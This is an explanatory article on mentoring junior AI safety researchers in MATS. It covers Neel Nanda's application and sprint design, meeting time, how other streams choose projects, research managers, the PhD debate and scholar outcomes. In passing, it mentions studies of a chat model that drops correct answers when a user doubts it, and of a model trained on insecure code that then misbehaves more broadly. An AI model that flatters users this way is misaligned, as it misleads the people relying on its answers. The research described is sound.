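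Studies of academic careers also suggest that imitation should be temporary. Brian Uzzi, who studied the careers of nearly 40,000 scientists and their mentors, told Kellogg Insight that mentees need to use their mentor's tacit knowledge to break new ground. The most successful mentees worked on different topics from their mentors. The evidence is mixed, however. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* found that biomedical researchers were more likely to get an independent position if their two main mentors had published on dissimilar subjects. But among the researchers who got one, those who trained the most people tended to publish work similar to their graduate mentor's.

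A second mentor can notice problems that the first one misses. Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, followed more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and neighbouring fields and found that doctoral students with several supervisors later did better than those with one. Students whose supervisors had very different expertise were more likely either to succeed outstandingly or to fail completely. These studies measure success by prizes, posts or numbers of students, over careers much longer than a fellowship. The most promising students may also have found the best mentors.

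A junior can also guard against imitation in ways that take less effort. Olah suggests writing out the strongest case for a rival school of research and asking where one's own community has been wrong in the past few years. The junior can also record the mentor's predictions next to their own and check both against what happened. After a few sprints, the junior may find that the mentor is still much better at spotting projects that will fail, but that they are already as good as the mentor at choosing the next experiment. The junior then has reason to start choosing the experiments while still asking the mentor about projects.

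## How mentors hand over decisions

Nanda asks applicants to his MATS stream to make research decisions before they have met him. In the round that opened in August 2025, applicants chose their own interpretability problem, worked on it for about 12 hours (20 at most) and sent him a write-up. He also published a long list of suggested problems. Applicants could study for as long as they liked beforehand and use AI tools freely, because he wanted to see how they would really work. In his ideal application, the applicant teaches him something new by stating a hypothesis, gathering evidence for and against it, and explaining both clearly. Applicants therefore go through all four stages of research in a few days.

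### From a 12-hour problem to a paper

About 32 of the applicants went on to a paid five-week online phase. For the first three weeks, they worked part-time and prepared however they thought best, for example by reading, attending talks or doing small projects together. For the last two weeks, they worked full-time in pairs on a research sprint. Nanda then chose about eight people, largely based on their sprints, to spend 12 weeks in Berkeley, where each pair wrote a paper. Scholars often stay another three to twelve months to finish the paper, and some write a second one. According to DMANET, the next round had the same design and numbers, with the online phase in February and March 2026 and the in-person phase from June to August.

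At each step, scholars are responsible for a longer piece of work. An applicant who chooses a bad problem loses a day or two, but a pair in Berkeley could lose most of a three-month fellowship. Nanda gives more help as the stakes rise. Applicants get written advice and a list of problems. In the online phase, they get some events and each other's company, but Nanda warns that he has more than 30 scholars to look after, and that this suits some people and not others. Regular supervision begins only in the 12-week phase, so that is when scholars mostly draw on his judgment.

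### What the mentor does in a meeting

Nanda describes his main role as lending scholars his research taste while helping them develop their own. He told 80,000 Hours that this can work in so little time because judgment can be applied quickly, even though it takes a long time to acquire, so he spends the meetings on that. Writing code takes up most of a researcher's week, and he can't do it for his scholars. He often doesn't read their code and hopes it doesn't have many bugs.

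He helps scholars choose a problem, decide which of several directions to pursue and design an experiment that would settle a question. He looks for other explanations of their results and points them to papers they have missed. He thinks pushing scholars to pivot is one of the most valuable things he does for them. Scholars have told him that he is good at finding flaws and generating ideas, but that he expects them to work independently and can be blunt.

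Suppose two junior researchers are studying why a chat model changes a correct answer when the user doubts it. They find that suppressing a pattern in the model's internal activity makes it do so 20% of the time instead of 60%, and they plan to spend the next week repeating the experiment on five more models. Their mentor takes two minutes to ask whether the model has become more confident or just ignores the user. The researchers can test this in a day by starting with a wrong answer and having the user correct it. If the model now ignores good corrections too, the result is much less interesting, and they have saved themselves a week of work.

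Running the test applies the mentor's judgment only to this result. If the pair also work out why they missed the objection, they may do the check themselves before they bring the next result. The meeting can then move on to a harder question, such as whether the finding is worth a paper.

Nanda's meetings take up less than 4% of a scholar's working time. He meets each pair for an hour and a half a week, or 18 hours over the 12 weeks, while MATS normally requires 40 hours a week from each scholar, or about 480 hours in total. Four pairs take him six hours a week, which he says he can fit into one evening. He also answers some questions on Slack, but each pair still has to make nearly all the daily decisions alone, so he tries to select people who can already work fairly independently.

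The true share is probably even smaller. In *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice*, a scholar who spent January to March 2026 in another stream, Team Shard, estimates that most scholars worked 10 to 12 hours on weekdays and a few more at weekends. Team Shard's mentors gave each pair just under an hour every Thursday to present its experiments and plan the next week. The scholar found these meetings incredibly valuable, but it was often "a little soul-crushing" to learn that a whole day's work could never have succeeded. The scholar also advises answering a mentor's Slack messages immediately, because the mentor is probably free then and midweek advice is very useful.

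### Who decides in other streams

MATS expects scholars to develop their research directions with their mentors and to become more independent as the programme goes on. The stream descriptions for summer 2026 and those in MATS's *Autumn 2026* show that mentors differ a lot in how much they leave undecided at the start.

| Stream | Who chooses the project | Scheduled time with mentors each week |
|---|---|---|
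| Defensive cybersecurity benchmarks | Mentors assign the direction and leave the tactics to the scholar | 1 hour |
| Scheming by AI models | Mentors set the high-level direction | 1 hour |
| AI control | Scholar picks from several proposals or pitches an idea | 1 hour |
| Alignment Research Center | Mentor and scholar decide together, within the centre's goals | At least 1 hour, often 2 to 3 |
| Anthropic and partner organisations | Scholar tries out projects that researchers have pitched, then ranks them | One project meeting |
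| AI and biosecurity | Scholar designs the project, and the mentor must agree to it | Two half-hours |

Scholars in the cybersecurity stream get plenty of practice choosing experiments but little choosing problems. In the Anthropic stream, scholars have about a week to try out the pitched projects before they state their preferences. This gives them some practice judging ideas, although an experienced researcher has already judged each idea worth pitching. Once a project starts, its primary mentor is the main decision-maker on key milestones. The biosecurity mentor gives scholars the most freedom but expects them to do the technical work, including debugging, on their own, so this stream suits people who already have the technical skills.

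Time spent looking for a project also varies. Team Shard's scholars spent about five of their 12 weeks on small experiments to find an idea that excited them. Most teams spend two weeks at most, by the retrospective's estimate. Five weeks gives scholars much more practice at the slowest skill to learn, but it leaves them only seven to find out whether they chose well. The autumn 2026 programme lasted ten weeks, which allows less time for a long search.

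Arthur Conmy, a former scholar of Nanda's who now has his own stream, puts more weight on speed. According to MATS's *Arthur Conmy*, he considers fast execution highly important. He also values a good sense of the right next step, but he enjoys being closely involved in projects and finds it "somewhat easier" to steer one than to teach someone to execute fast from scratch. In May 2026, MATS listed a weekly one-hour group meeting for his stream and frequent extra meetings to check on scholars.

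Conmy and Nanda agree that a mentor can supply judgment with little effort. Nanda wants to teach it to scholars, while Conmy is more willing to keep supplying it to those who already work quickly. A fast scholar could learn a lot from Conmy's approach, because finishing more experiments means seeing more good decisions and their results, but would still need to make some of those decisions to learn how to lead. Conmy's preference gives slow programmers a good reason to practise execution before applying.

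Conmy is also the clearest example of a scholar who became a lead. He lists a mathematics degree from Cambridge, about a year at the safety organisation Redwood Research, then MATS and a job at Google DeepMind, both in 2023. By 2025 he was running the company's applied interpretability team, which tries to turn interpretability research into tools for Google's products. By November 2026 he had moved to Anthropic. He had already worked on a well-known interpretability paper at Redwood before he joined Nanda's stream, so his career shows how quickly an able researcher can become a lead but is weak evidence of how long a novice would need.

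### What research managers add

Mentors usually have full-time jobs, so MATS also gives scholars a research manager to talk to. Research managers meet most scholars and mentors every week, help with plans and obstacles, coordinate projects, and assist with grant applications. The retrospective compares them to life coaches who specialise in research and describes them as surprisingly helpful. Because mentors don't work for MATS, the managers also represent MATS when a scholar and a mentor have a problem with each other.

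According to *Applying to MATS*, scholars have usually written a research plan or project proposal during the programme and presented a poster at the end. A manager who notices that the plan is late, or that a pair of scholars has been postponing a decision for two weeks, can get them to write down their options and take those options to the mentor.

MATS scholars get a lot from the programme besides mentorship. In winter 2023–24, when MATS introduced research management in its current form, scholars rated their mentorship 8.1 out of 10 on average, but only 38% called it the most valuable part of the programme. Other scholars can also be a great help. The retrospective describes two dead ends that its author avoided after learning in casual conversation that other people were already working on the same ideas but had not published yet.

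### Too much steering and too little

A mentor who steers too much turns a scholar who owned a project back into someone who carries out tasks. The signs are clearer in meetings than in the paper, which may still be good. Scholars report their results and wait for instructions, they can't name an option they considered and rejected, and their work slows down when the mentor is away. They may also never disagree with the mentor. Gleave and colleagues congratulate students who begin to disagree with their supervisors, because those students are on the way to becoming research leads.

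A beginner with too little help may spend weeks on an experiment that an experienced researcher would have rejected in a minute. Others choose small, safe projects because nobody encourages them to try anything harder. Gleave and colleagues say many PhD students waste their freedom this way, and they think most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week. Nanda's pairs get three times as much, though two people share it. Because the meetings are weekly, a pair can't follow a bad plan for much more than a week before someone questions it.

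Mentors can give too much direction or too little, and correcting one mistake can easily lead to the other. Asking "what do you think?" helps a scholar who waits for instructions, but does little for one who has no idea where to start. Before giving an opinion, the mentor can ask the scholar to propose a next step and explain the reason for it. If the proposal is sound, the scholar can make similar decisions alone from then on. If it is confident but wrong, the scholar needs more correction. If the scholar has no proposal, the mentor can offer two or three options and ask the scholar to choose.

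### Whether a PhD trains leads better

A PhD gives a scholar years to learn to lead research, compared with months in a fellowship. In a March 2024 post, Adam Gleave and colleagues argued that a PhD should be the default for people who want to become research leads, though not for most people in AI safety. The post mainly gives the views of Gleave, who has a PhD from Berkeley and founded the research non-profit FAR.AI.

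Like Nanda, he starts from the idea that a good mentor can quickly tell how promising an idea is, while testing it may take six months. A student who proposes an idea every week could get about 26 reactions in that time. At a strong university, the student can learn to predict the judgment of several good researchers instead of one. Supervisors have a reason to help, because other academics judge them partly by their students' success. Students also get three to five years of funding, long enough to try at least two ambitious agendas. Engineers at companies and non-profits usually work on an agenda someone else has set, so they become good at execution but seldom test their own ideas. Gleave and colleagues still advise PhD students to begin with other people's ideas and move to their own after a year or two, which is the same order Nanda recommends but over a longer period.

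Nanda thinks he would have had a far less successful career if he had done a PhD. A student gives up four to six years of direct experience, and the pressure to publish discourages people from admitting the limits of their work. Supervisors vary enormously, and the famous ones often have the least time. He thinks students should leave as soon as they have a better opportunity, and he persuaded Josh Engels to drop out of a PhD in interpretability and join his team. But he conceded Gleave's main point when he told 80,000 Hours that the field still needs people who can set new agendas, and that a PhD is often a better place to learn this because "no one can really stop you" from doing what you want. Managers in industry are less likely to give researchers that freedom.

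The evidence on both sides is thin. Gleave and colleagues observe that most research leads at industry labs seem to have PhDs, but this may only reflect who the labs hired. Nanda did well without one, but he attributes his success mostly to luck and to joining a tiny field just before it grew. Gleave's argument is also weaker in interpretability than elsewhere, since he accepts that working without a mentor may do little harm in a field where experiments give fast feedback. He estimates it takes about five years to become a lead and says the path looks unattractive to anyone who expects transformative AI within that time, as more people do now than when he wrote.

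A PhD is therefore hard to justify for someone who already has a good mentor, unless it offers freedom they can't get elsewhere. Nanda and Gleave recommend asking a supervisor's current students what the supervisor is like. Shorter programs also offer some of that freedom. MATS offers extensions of 6 to 12 months, and in recent cohorts about 80% of scholars who applied got one. In 2026, MATS also launched a residency that supports researchers for 6 to 24 months while they pursue an ambitious agenda. Applications for its winter 2027 intake closed only in October 2026, so nobody knows yet how well it trains leads.

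### What became of the scholars

By August 2025, Nanda had mentored about 50 junior researchers in three years and supervised more than 30 papers through MATS. He says the typical scholar publishes at least one paper at a top machine learning conference as joint first author. Seven former scholars, including Conmy, were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies, and two others led research teams at the British government's AI Security Institute. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* lists Joseph Bloom, whom Nanda mentored, as the institute's head of model transparency. At least three of the roughly 50 had therefore gone on to lead a team.

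In one 2025 cohort of Nanda's scholars, five of the eight were nearly new to interpretability. Halfway through the programme, some of them had helped explain why a model trained to write insecure code also starts behaving badly in other ways. They learned the field fast, but they may already have had good judgment, since Nanda's recent scholars have included postdocs, software engineers, quantitative traders and a former entrepreneur.

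The median participant rates the online phase as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would have done otherwise. MATS reports that, across all its streams, 75% of people who finished before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security, and that its researchers have produced more than 215 publications in four years.

MATS and Nanda both choose people who were likely to succeed anyway, so none of this shows that the training caused the success. According to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*, about 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026 and about 120 (roughly one in 18) received offers. For winter 2027, MATS used an assessment of research taste to choose among applicants for empirical research, so some scholars will have shown the skill before any mentor teaches it. Nanda watches about 32 people do research for two weeks and keeps the best quarter. A good reference from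 him may also get a scholar a job whether or not their judgment has improved. The participants' ratings have a different weakness because they depend on guesses about how participants would otherwise have spent the time.

A fairer test would compare the people who just made it into Nanda's final eight with those who just missed. Each round would have very few such people, and many of those who miss out still get help. In the same 2025 cohort, Nanda helped eight to ten of them turn their sprint projects into papers, and five found other mentors in MATS. Conmy also interviews people from the sprint whom Nanda can't take. Because of this help, even a careful comparison would probably underestimate what a mentor adds.
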